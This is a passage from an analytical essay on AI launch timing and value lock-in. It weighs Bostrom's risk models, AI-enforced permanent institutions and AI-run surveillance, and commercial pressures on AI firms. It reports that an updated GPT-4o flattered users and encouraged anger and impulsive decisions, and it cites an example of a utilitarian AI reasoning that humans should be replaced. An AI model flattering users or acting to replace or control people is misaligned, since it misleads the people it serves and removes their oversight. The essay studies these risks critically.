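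Poor people have a different reason to hurry, because their lives could improve more. With the same risk, the same rate of progress and a 3% discount rate, people whose lives would become longer but no better should wait about eleven years. If their lives would also become ten times as good, they should wait about four. This difference depends almost entirely on discounting. Without it, the risk at which people should launch is 18.6% if life gets no better and 19.1% if it becomes ten times as good.

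Bostrom then considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. Governments that gave extra weight to the interests of the poor, old and sick would have to choose an earlier launch date than if they weighed everyone's interests equally. He argues that people in poor countries still have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries, although their lower average age narrows the gap.

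The argument assumes that the poor would get the medicine. Bostrom considers who benefits only as far as this depends on the launch date, though he notes that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others. A farmer in Malawi faces the same risk of extinction as a software engineer in California. If the treatments never reach him and his life does not improve in other ways, he bears that risk without benefit, whatever the launch date.

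Another objection is that people who have lived for about seventy years have had a full life and would gain little from living longer. If so, governments should give priority to the young, who would be better off waiting. Bostrom replies that old age seems unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of their last year they would trade for spending the rest of it in excellent health. Over two-thirds would trade a month or less.

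The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it weakens another part of Bostrom's case. A patient who would give up only one month in twelve for excellent health must think her present life at least eleven-twelfths as good as a healthy one, so she has a good deal to lose if a launch goes wrong. The case for hurrying on her behalf has to rest on how little time she has left rather than on a poor quality of life.

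Ordinary opinion surveys of whether older and poorer people are keener on AI can't settle the claim. Bostrom points out that people's stated preferences may differ from what would be best for them. An 80-year-old woman who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may be thinking of her grandchildren, or she may doubt that AI will ever cure ageing. A young man in Lagos who says he welcomes AI may be thinking of a translation app. A useful survey would have to describe the gamble and its odds, and compare answers across ages and incomes.

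### Where bad values would enter

Bostrom's simplest model also has a version that allows for quality of life. If *q₀* is the quality of life now and *q₁* the quality after a successful launch, launching now is better than never launching when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Bostrom uses this formula for lives that stay as good as they are now or get better, but it also works for lives that get worse. The following figures are calculated from his formula and do not appear in the paper. Suppose the first companies to deploy superintelligence gave it such poor values that life afterwards was half as good as it is now. The tolerable risk of extinction would fall only from 97% to about 94%. If life were a tenth as good, the tolerable risk would still be 71%, because 1,400 years of such a life would be worth more than 40 years at today's quality.

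Badly chosen values therefore make little difference in this version, but only because it does not discount the future. At a discount rate of 3%, a launch that made life half as good would not be worthwhile even if it were perfectly safe. The formula also requires life after the launch to be worth living. If an AI-backed dictatorship made people's lives worse than death, living under it for 1,400 years would be far worse than living under it for 40.

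The timing model leaves out something more important to the argument for waiting. It assumes that the quality of life after launch does not depend on the launch date, while people who want to wait say a superintelligence launched later would have better values. A small change lets the model represent their view. Suppose a launch today would kill nobody but would permanently make life half as good as it is now, and each year of delay removed 10% of this loss. Without discounting or extra caution, permanently losing half the quality of life counts exactly as much as a 50% risk of death, so the best wait is the same, a little over nine years.

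On this evidence, the argument for waiting is compatible with Bostrom's mathematics, even for someone who cares only about people alive today. But anyone making that argument needs evidence that a delay would improve the values people choose, and Bostrom does not consider in his paper whether it would.

### Consent, and the people who would die

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *full speed ahead* that the paper does not mention consent. He thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence, but not of everyone, because requiring that would amount to a ban. He also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would reject even 1% and find the question absurd.

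Häggström is guessing about their answers, but the surgery analogy makes consent look simpler than it is. A heart patient risks her own life and can refuse the operation, whereas a launch would risk the lives of eight billion people, including the 20-year-old who would prefer to wait thirteen years. Bostrom answered a similar complaint from another reader by saying that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can help inform it. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, because people can study the consequences of each choice without deciding who has the right to make it. But nobody could use the result to justify a launch without also saying who may decide.

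A reader on the forum LessWrong made a different objection, based on footnote 21, where Bostrom writes that the probability of doom could also stand for the share of the population expected to die at launch. A 97% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years of life. The reader thought nearly everyone would find the second case horrible, and argued that the first is even worse because it would probably leave nobody to have children or rebuild.

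He replied that the simple model does not show that such a risk is acceptable, and that there may be a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing technology to progress. He also said that some people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances, and a lottery would give some people 1,400 years and others none. The reader answered that the objection also applies to the more careful models. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the timing formula is when the risk is still 32%.

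The distinction between killing and allowing people to die helps justify a government's decision not to stop other people's research. It does much less to justify a company's decision to launch the system, since the company would be doing the dangerous thing itself. Most people accept some risk of death from new technology, such as cars, so the analogy with certain killing can't rule out every launch. But in the model, a 19% risk is equivalent to the certain deaths of about 1.5 billion people, and anyone who uses the model should be willing to defend that comparison.

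### Counting people who do not yet exist

Häggström also objects in *full speed ahead* to leaving out future generations, whom he and many other people care about. He regards Bostrom's promise to study them in later work as a way to avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion. Another reader pointed out that, by the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. In the simplest model, a 3% chance of success would have been enough. If an earlier generation had taken that gamble and lost, nobody alive today would have been born.

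Bostrom replied that he does not consider this view of ethics the whole truth. He thinks it could be part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can learn from studying the parts separately. He also argued that governments in practice give far more weight to their present citizens than to all the people who might ever live. This is probably true, but governments also neglect foreigners, and few people would treat that neglect as a guide to how the world should decide about its own survival.

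His own 2003 argument for putting safety ahead of speed shows how much depends on this choice. If all possible future people count and civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a one-year delay would lose at most a billionth of that future, while lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth ten million years of it. In a 2013 paper, which Häggström quotes in *full speed ahead*, Bostrom valued reducing that risk by one millionth of a percentage point more than a hundred million lives. Häggström was uneasy about policymakers taking that figure literally, too.

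The timing formula gives a later launch date if what matters is whether humanity has a long future. Individual deaths during the wait then hardly count, and the main danger of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. Suppose that this other risk is 0.1% a year and that safety research again removes 10% of AI's risk each year. People should then wait until AI's risk falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 10.5), or about 0.9%, instead of launching at 19%. If the initial risk is 50%, they should wait about 38 years instead of nine.

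Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues that Bostrom's 2003 argument fits asteroids better than AI. An asteroid could end all complex life on Earth, but AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably survive, build their own civilisation and perhaps settle other planets. In his view, humanity's destruction by AI would be a terrible disaster for eight billion people, but it would not destroy the vast future Bostrom had in mind. Comparing only the near-term effects, he would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point.

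Barnett says that nearly a billion people would die of disease and old age during such a decade. At Bostrom's rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die from all causes in a decade, and faster AI would not save all of them. Barnett's second judgment still holds at the lower figure, because one percentage point of extinction risk equals about 80 million deaths among people alive today.

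Barnett's objection to the 2003 argument is weaker. It holds only if an AI civilisation would be worth about as much as a human one, and nobody knows whether AI systems would have experiences. Bostrom estimated that humanity could have more than 10^23 descendants. If there were only a 1% chance that the AI systems that replaced them would feel nothing, the expected loss would still be 10^21 lives, far more than the number of people alive today. Barnett therefore has to rely more on his doubts about long-term forecasts. He compares AI with housing policy, where experts disagree even about the next twenty or thirty years. But some predictions about the distant future are easy, such as that humanity will have no descendants if everyone dies.

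## The objection that early deployment makes present values permanent

The effects of early choices about AI may, like those of extinction, be predictable a million years ahead. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that these choices could last that long because AI could hold a set of values in place. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he compared present society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may soon set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) called the claims behind this comparison contentious, including the claim that societies tend to be flexible early and rigid later.

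MacAskill defended this view more fully in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century, and most of that fall to come from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

### A society of 1800 that could fix its values

Suppose that in 1800 the British government had AGI and enough power to fix its values permanently for the whole world. Suppose its ministers meant well and asked the wisest people they knew to write those values down. The result would probably have protected property and trial by jury, but it would also have denied women the vote and might well have kept slavery. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, by Wyman-McCarthy, reports that most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the transatlantic slave trade at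 all considered it an unalterable fact. According to a forum post, *animal welfare in 1800*, ordinary people agreed that animals could suffer but mostly did not think this suffering morally important.

*What We Owe the Future* estimates in its notes that slaves made up 10 to 20% of the population in many agricultural societies. If slavery had become permanent worldwide at 10%, about 800 million people would be slaves today.

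The ministers would have had no reliable way to tell which of their values later generations would reject, and people today are in the same position. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown says he would not be surprised if people 30, 50 or 120 years from now condemned our treatment of animals.

The people enslaved in 1800 had an interest in being free, whatever later generations thought, so the case against slavery does not depend on modern taste. This is a reply to a sceptic who might say that our horror at 1800 is little evidence that values have improved. The sceptic's reason is that every age prefers its own values, so people would feel the same horror if values had merely drifted.

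MacAskill also uses abolition to argue that moral changes which now seem inevitable might never have happened. 80,000 Hours, introducing a podcast interview with Brown, noted that a persistent effort to ban slavery got going only once in history. If abolition had been bound to happen, we would expect several independent movements. This is suggestive, though once the British campaign had spread across the world, a second movement would have had little left to do. The thought experiment works even if free debate would always have ended slavery eventually, because a permanent government of 1800 could have stopped the debate.

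### How AI could hold values in place

Some values have lasted a long time without AI. Confucianism was fairly obscure before China's Han dynasty adopted it, and it then remained influential for over a thousand years, as *short summary of what we owe the future* recounts. But emperors had to rely on books and on officials who interpreted those books in their own way.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) explain how AI could remove these limits. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, and argue that people could use it to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen set of values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

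The institution would first have to store its values without loss. Writing does this badly because it records too little. The Bible doesn't mention gene editing, for example, and its writers are no longer alive to ask. An AGI that understood the founders' values could answer questions the founders never considered, and the institution could consult an unchanged copy in any later century. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

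Computers can preserve such a mind almost perfectly by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. Suppose each copy of a bit (a single 0 or 1) has a 1% chance of flipping in a year. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two flip, and the chance of that is about 0.03%. With five copies the chance is about 0.001%, and each further pair reduces it by a factor of about thirty. This calculation assumes that copies fail independently, but a fire could destroy every copy in a building, so the institution would also need to spread them over many places.

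Next, the institution would need AI systems that carried out these values faithfully. Its founders would have to solve alignment, but Finnveden and colleagues think this would be easier for them than it is for companies now. Human-level AI would be enough, and an institution without rivals could use slow and expensive methods.

Even a well-aligned AI might change its values as it learned about the world, as people do. The institution could therefore keep resetting its AI systems to a state it had tested. For an important decision, it could start many fresh copies of the original AI, present the case to each in a different order and take a majority vote. If some argument regularly changed the copies' judgments, the institution could keep it from them or, in the extreme, forbid moral philosophy altogether.

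Finally, it would have to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution with uncontested military and economic power, which could, if necessary, assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022 they estimated that renting about as much computing power as a human brain has cost $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching everyone would cost several times the world's annual output. But they also cite estimates that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. A hundredfold fall would bring the cost below $900 per person per year.

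Such an institution would be protected from most of the things that changed values in the past:

| Cause of change | Past example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | New leaders changed the ideology of communist China and the Soviet Union | AI systems that do not age, or medicine that keeps rulers alive |
| Rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup or refuse to stop one | AI-run armies and police that stay loyal |
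| Conquest and foreign influence | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years; Japan took up guns again after an American fleet arrived in 1853 | A world government, or borders that nobody can successfully attack |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | A lead so large that no invention lets a rival catch up, or an end to major inventions |
| Natural disaster | Droughts and epidemics weaken a government | Copies in many places, and energy sources that do not depend on the sun |

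Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. If that is right, loyal AI soldiers would do far more than a cure for ageing to keep a dictator in power.

MacAskill also describes how values could be locked in without a dictator or secret police. He expects most future minds to be AI systems whose preferences people choose, and he thinks parents may be able to choose their children's preferences too. Each generation could then make sure that the next shared its values.

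A government could also secure its power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A government with a constant 5% chance of losing power each year has less than a 1% chance of lasting a century. If it halves that risk every ten years, it has a better than one-in-three chance of never losing power. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

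### What the authors do not claim

Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in would be feasible, but they don't claim that it is likely or that it would be possible as soon as AGI existed. They argue that an institution could last for millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. They think less effort than this might be enough, and that values might even settle by default once people stopped ageing, had made every major invention and could easily align AI with any goal. They also admit that they can't rule out every source of drift. For example, almost nobody might want an institution whose goals its founders could not later change, or most people might come to agree about ethics after thinking for long enough.

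The argument for waiting is an objection to hasty lock-in, and they do not regard lock-in as always bad. Permanent protection of basic human rights might be good, and so might a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. A society could also fix only the rules for changing its values, such as voting and free debate. Their definition of value lock-in even includes a thoughtful society that stays open to new arguments but has already considered so many that it is unlikely to change course.

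MacAskill goes further and thinks events in our lifetimes are reasonably likely to have lasting effects of this kind. Leaders have often tried to entrench themselves, and with advanced AI they would have better advice on how to do it and would live longer.

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky argues that a society that hasn't locked in its values keeps getting new chances to do so, but once it has, it may never get a chance to undo it. If the chance of lock-in were 0.1% each year, it would be about 63% over a thousand years. The yearly chance could fall, for instance if a treaty against lock-in worked, but a treaty that worked forever would itself lock something in.

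All of this concerns an institution that controls armies and police. A company that releases a chatbot controls neither, so critics of early deployment need to explain how ordinary products could make values permanent.

### Opinions that pass between people and models

Early deployment might make present values permanent through a feedback loop. Language models learn from what people write. People who ask the models for advice absorb some of the answers, and later models learn from what those people write. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied whether this loop could entrench opinions that nobody had chosen to preserve.

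They began with a mathematical model in which one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making imprecise measurements and tells the AI what she believes. The AI combines these reports and announces the result to everyone. People treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions, so they count those opinions twice. The group fails to settle on the truth if

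(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting someone else's belief as much as one's own. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. At or below it, the group finds the truth.

This result is less alarming than it looks. The theorem does not measure how far from the truth the group ends up. The outcome also depends heavily on how the AI combines the reports. If it gave 100 people together only as much weight as one person, λ₁ would be 0.01, and the group would go wrong only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues also note that people check facts and that models can gain abilities from sources other than human opinion.

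In a second study, they used a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, to play 100 people with opinions on disputed questions from the discussion site Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, these simulated people consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had summarised all their opinions. On all four questions, opinions converged near one end of the scale. On whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring, the average rose from near the middle of the 0-to-1 scale to about 0.9. But real people might be much harder to sway, because the simulated people received no new evidence and the researchers had told them how far to trust the authority.

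The best evidence about real people comes from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues arranged the ideas in users' messages into a tree of related concepts and measured how widely those about morality, politics and religion were spread across it. If the loop narrows people's thinking, this spread should shrink faster after a model version trained on newer human data replaces an old one.

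On their main measure, it did so after all three replacements they could study. Some other measures gave mixed results for the last one. Over the whole period, diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among those to GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other influences, all six measures pointed downwards, but only two results were statistically significant.

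Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and do not know why diversity dropped when new versions appeared. Their measure also tracks what people mention to a chatbot, which may differ from what they believe. A user can stop asking about abortion without changing her mind about it. Even if the effect is real, it is at most an early stage of entrenchment, because people could still read other things, argue with each other and train models differently.

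### Written values that companies can still revise

Companies also choose some of a model's values deliberately. Anthropic published a written constitution for Claude in 2023 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026. To instil such values, it developed a training method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, then learns from the improved versions. OpenAI's Model Spec, published in May 2024 and revised several times in 2025, describes how the company's models should behave and whose instructions take priority when they conflict.

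These documents are easy to change, which is evidence that deploying today's models does not make their values permanent. But the companies decide what changes to make, and they do so under commercial pressure.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill considers what might happen if a company or government built superintelligence under such a constitution. He thinks the most obvious arrangement would let the project's governing board change the constitution and settle unclear cases. If superintelligence gave the project a decisive advantage over everyone else, the board could end up running something like a world government. This route from a company's choices to lock-in is much more direct than the gradual narrowing of opinion, but it requires one project to get very far ahead.

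Models might also become harder to revise for technical reasons. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that a model's character will become more fixed as the model grows more capable. One test is to train a model out of a refusal it has learned and measure how much ability it loses. If the hypothesis is right, this loss should increase much more steeply past a certain level of capability. To change a very capable model's values, a company would then have to damage the model or train a new one. It might instead leave a flaw that it would have corrected in a weaker model.

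### From lock-in to delay

Even if all these dangers are real, AGI would make lock-in feasible whenever it arrived. If deploying it carried a 20% risk of permanently bad values in both 2030 and 2040, waiting would forgo ten years of benefits without reducing the risk. Delay helps only if people would by then have better values, have better institutions for preventing a seizure of power, or take more care.

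The example of 1800 shows that the effect of waiting depends heavily on the length of the delay. France had abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, but Napoleon restored it in 1802, so a French government that waited two years would have locked in worse values. A British government that waited seven years would have banned the slave trade first. By 1900 every country in the Americas had abolished slavery, but European empires ruled much of Africa and Asia, and very few countries let women vote. If the world had waited until 1941, Nazi Germany might have chosen which values to make permanent.

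A pause of a year or two, such as Amodei has in mind, is therefore unlikely to improve anyone's values much, even if values are improving in the long run. It could be long enough, though, to pass a law or agree on safeguards.

Most of MacAskill's proposals are about institutions. He suggests that major new laws and treaties should expire unless renewed, so that they don't make present values permanent. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to lapse after 19 years for the same reason. MacAskill's modern example is Intelsat, an international satellite network that began under interim agreements. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join. Negotiations over permanent agreements started after five years, and those agreements took effect four years later.

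Some of his suggestions would even speed up AI development. He says democracies could remove unnecessary regulatory barriers to their own AI development so that autocracies don't dominate the world. If the leading developers now have better values than those who might overtake them, the risk of lock-in is a reason to develop AI faster.

He also proposes slowing AI progress, but mainly during an "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves AI. If a century of change happened in ten years, a parliament that took two years to pass a law would face twenty years' worth of new inventions by the time it finished. Stretching the ten years to thirty would give people more time for each decision, but delaying the start would not. This is a good argument for a slower transition, but a much weaker one for keeping today's models off the market.

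MacAskill sees two obstacles to such a slowdown. A country that slowed down might fear that a rival would get ahead, and governments would find it hard to enforce limits on software improvements. He is more hopeful about what leaders want, because few would welcome an economy that doubled every six months and might remove them from power.

### Drift, rivals and better moral reasoning

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortal AI would have stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values change. Software does not age either, but its values also change, and it tends to work less well over time. These comparisons are weakened by the fact that people often change firms and software on purpose, whereas the institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe would exist to prevent such changes.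 Even so, an institution that keeps resetting its AI and avoiding troublesome ideas will probably learn more slowly than one that does not, and it can keep doing this only if it has no serious rivals.

Karnofsky thinks technology is less likely to remove competition between societies than the other causes of change he lists, but he describes several ways competition could end. A country that developed advanced AI a few months before the others might gain a scientific lead equivalent to several centuries. The major powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty, or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. Even if competition continued, its outcome might be predictable, because it could favour beings that did little except work and fight for resources. People might then be just as unable to change the winning values, even though no government had chosen them.

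Hanson worries more about attempts to control competition, because he thinks values would converge much faster under a central power that regulated competition than under competition itself. This is a serious problem for the argument for waiting, since an authority that could stop every company and government from deploying advanced AI would already have much of the power that lock-in requires. MacAskill acknowledges a similar danger in plans for a single AI project, and he prefers plans that divide power among companies or democratic countries. A company that delays only its own product does not create this danger, but its rivals can still deploy theirs.

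Accelerationists can also reply that AI could help people reason better about ethics, so faster AI would bring faster moral progress. *ProgressGym* (2024), an early attempt to build tools for this, uses texts written between 1221 and 2022 to create language models for each century. Researchers can use these models to test whether an AI can follow or predict changes in human values instead of preserving those of one period. This could make lock-in less likely, but correctly predicting a change in values does not show whether the change is for the better.

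More intelligent AI will not necessarily be more moral. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) gives the example of a very powerful utilitarian AI that concludes that humans use too much space and energy, and that replacing them with AIs would produce more pleasure. AI advisers are safer than AI rulers because people can reject their advice. But if everyone consulted the same few advisers, the narrowing of opinion that Qiu and colleagues looked for could become a danger.

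If an AI adviser had been trained on everything in print in 1800, its training data would have included the abolitionists' writings, Mary Wollstonecraft's defence of the rights of women, and Jeremy Bentham's question about whether animals can suffer. Many more of the books would have taken the opposite views for granted. The adviser could have helped Parliament see its mistakes only if its makers had trained it to weigh arguments rather than repeat the majority view, and if Parliament had still been free to change its mind.

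## The objection that profit decides which values are deployed

Critics of early deployment think AI companies are tempted to let their products repeat the majority view, because most customers hold it. A company selling an AI adviser in 1800 would have had the same commercial reason to do so. The critics argue that companies in a race deploy whatever earns money soonest and tune it to what sells. Customers then build habits around the products, investors come to depend on the income, and lawmakers write rules to suit both, so changing course becomes harder every year. If advanced AI made these arrangements permanent, later generations would live under values that companies chose because they were profitable in the 2020s.

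### Why rivals skip care that they would both prefer

The argument holds even if executives aren't greedy. Suppose two firms compete for a market worth $12 billion, which they split equally if they launch at the same time. Each can spend $1 billion and several months on care, such as testing its model and asking the public how the model should behave. If only one firm skips this, it launches first and takes $10 billion, leaving $2 billion for its rival. But every careless launch costs each firm an expected $2 billion, because an accident with one company's AI could turn customers and lawmakers against the whole industry. The table gives the resulting profits in billions of dollars, with firm A's first.

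| | Firm B takes care | Firm B skips care |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A takes care** | 5, 5 | −1, 8 |
| **Firm A skips care** | 8, −1 | 2, 2 |

Each firm earns $3 billion more by skipping care, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip it and earn $2 billion each, although each would have earned $5 billion if both had taken care. A fine of more than $3 billion for skipping care would change both firms' choices, and so would an enforceable agreement to take care.

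These figures are invented. The trap would disappear if a careless launch cost the firm responsible more than $5 billion, because the firm would then take care without any law. Real companies also launch many products and can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026.

Still, Anthropic described a similar situation to investors when it prepared to go public that autumn. It warned that a serious incident with any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its own business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also warned that other companies might not adopt similar safety measures, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported.

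The table leaves out harm to everyone else. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its owners would bear at most a tenth of it. Even a rational company would therefore spend too little on preventing such an accident.

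### A model that learned to flatter

The clearest example of a company tuning AI to what people like is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, after users complained that the model praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model had also encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions.

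In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained the cause. During training, a model learns to give answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on how often users clicked "thumbs up" or "thumbs down". It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main score, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and users in a small trial liked the new version. The company released it and later called that decision wrong.

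Customers punished a bad product and its maker fixed it within days, as defenders of markets can point out, but the same customers' clicks had helped to cause the problem. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI soon restored that model for paying subscribers. Customers are good at punishing flattery that they notice, but slightly weaker flattery might have pleased them for years.

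Business customers may be stricter. In Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei attributes Anthropic's commercial success partly to its work on safety, since businesses want models they can easily control and understand. A bank that uses AI to write software loses money if the AI praises faulty code. But customers can also use a controllable model to harm people who aren't customers. A landlord, for example, might pay well for an AI that reliably rejects tenants with small children.

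### Who pays for the answers

Advertising could give companies a more lasting reason to hold users' attention. Altman called it a "last resort" in 2024. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a test of advertisements in ChatGPT for US users of the free version and the cheapest subscription, and began the test the next month. It promised to label the advertisements, keep them from influencing answers and never sell users' data to advertisers.

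Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over the plan, wrote in the New York Times that the first advertisements would probably follow these rules. She worried about later ones, because the company would by then have a strong financial reason to break its own rules. Her concern is a forecast, and OpenAI's promises are specific enough for outsiders to notice some violations. Subtler changes would be harder to detect, such as a model gradually learning to prolong conversations without anyone inserting an advertiser's message into an answer.

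Advertising also lets people use AI without paying for it, which matters if AI is to reach the poor. And competition gives users a choice. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertisements and made Super Bowl commercials about the promise. It could afford this more easily than OpenAI because much of its revenue comes from customers who pay to use its models for coding, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

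Andreessen's prediction that competition would keep lowering prices has held up well for AI so far. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the cost of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. But lower prices don't resolve the objection about values, because a free AI adviser that flatters its users will influence more people than an expensive one.

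### Promises under commercial pressure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. In October 2025 OpenAI removed the caps and turned the company into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

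This change removed a limit on private profit, but it also added a legal restraint. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the conversion, obtained a commitment that directors would consider only OpenAI's mission in decisions about safety and security. Investors had no obvious reason to ask for that condition, so it supports the reply that law can constrain companies.

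Anthropic's pledge to pause is a better test of the race argument, because the company gave up a costly promise and explained why. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause training more capable models if it could not make them adequately safe. In the third version, published in February 2026, Anthropic dropped this commitment and promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks. It would now consider delaying only if it had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

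In the payoff table, a firm that expects its rival to skip care would reason this way. The reasoning may be right, and a company could follow it purely out of concern for safety. A non-profit laboratory or a government with the same rivals would also hesitate to stop alone. The revision is therefore strong evidence that rivalry weakens promises, but only moderate evidence that profit does. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic still won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. He also thinks its business plan depends on AI that improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

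Anthropic has structured itself so that outside shareholders can't force it to put profit first. In November 2026 investors bought $81.3 billion of its shares in the largest initial public offering in history. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the offering, sets out who will control the company. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects most of its directors. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

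These rules also make it hard for anyone else to force the company to put the public first. Legal experts interviewed for the Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said that Anthropic has wide leeway in judging whether it benefits society. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance these interests, so people who are merely affected by its products can't. This structure may protect good values from the market if the founders are wise, but it also gives seven people unusual influence over a technology that billions may use.

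Voting power does not pay for computers either. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that by 10 November Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, almost all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue between July and September at $17.0 billion. A full year at that rate would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due.

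Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before the sale of shares, so it is not about to run out of money. But its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its costs are fixed. If it deliberately sold much less AI for several years, it would have to renegotiate its contracts or find someone else to use the computers.

In the same filing, Anthropic warned that its models might improve faster than its safety measures. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging this danger. Companies list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic expects, and the contracts are better evidence of the pressure on it.

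### How the rest of society adapts

Commercial choices can outlast the conditions that produced them. During the Second World War, the American government limited wages, so employers competed for workers by offering health insurance. Congress later confirmed the favourable tax treatment of this insurance, and insurers, hospitals and trade unions adapted to it. More than eighty years later, most working-age Americans still get their insurance through an employer, although few experts would design such a system today.

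Similar arrangements could form around AI. A school that teaches through one company's AI tutor would have to rewrite its lessons to switch to another. Companies with large incomes can also spend some of that money on politics. In 2025 Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI regulation. The industry is divided, however, and in 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

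The insurance example shows entrenchment rather than lock-in, since Congress has changed parts of the system and could still change it further. Two essays from 2025 offer explanations of why ordinary people might lose the power to make such changes.

### Governments that no longer need their people

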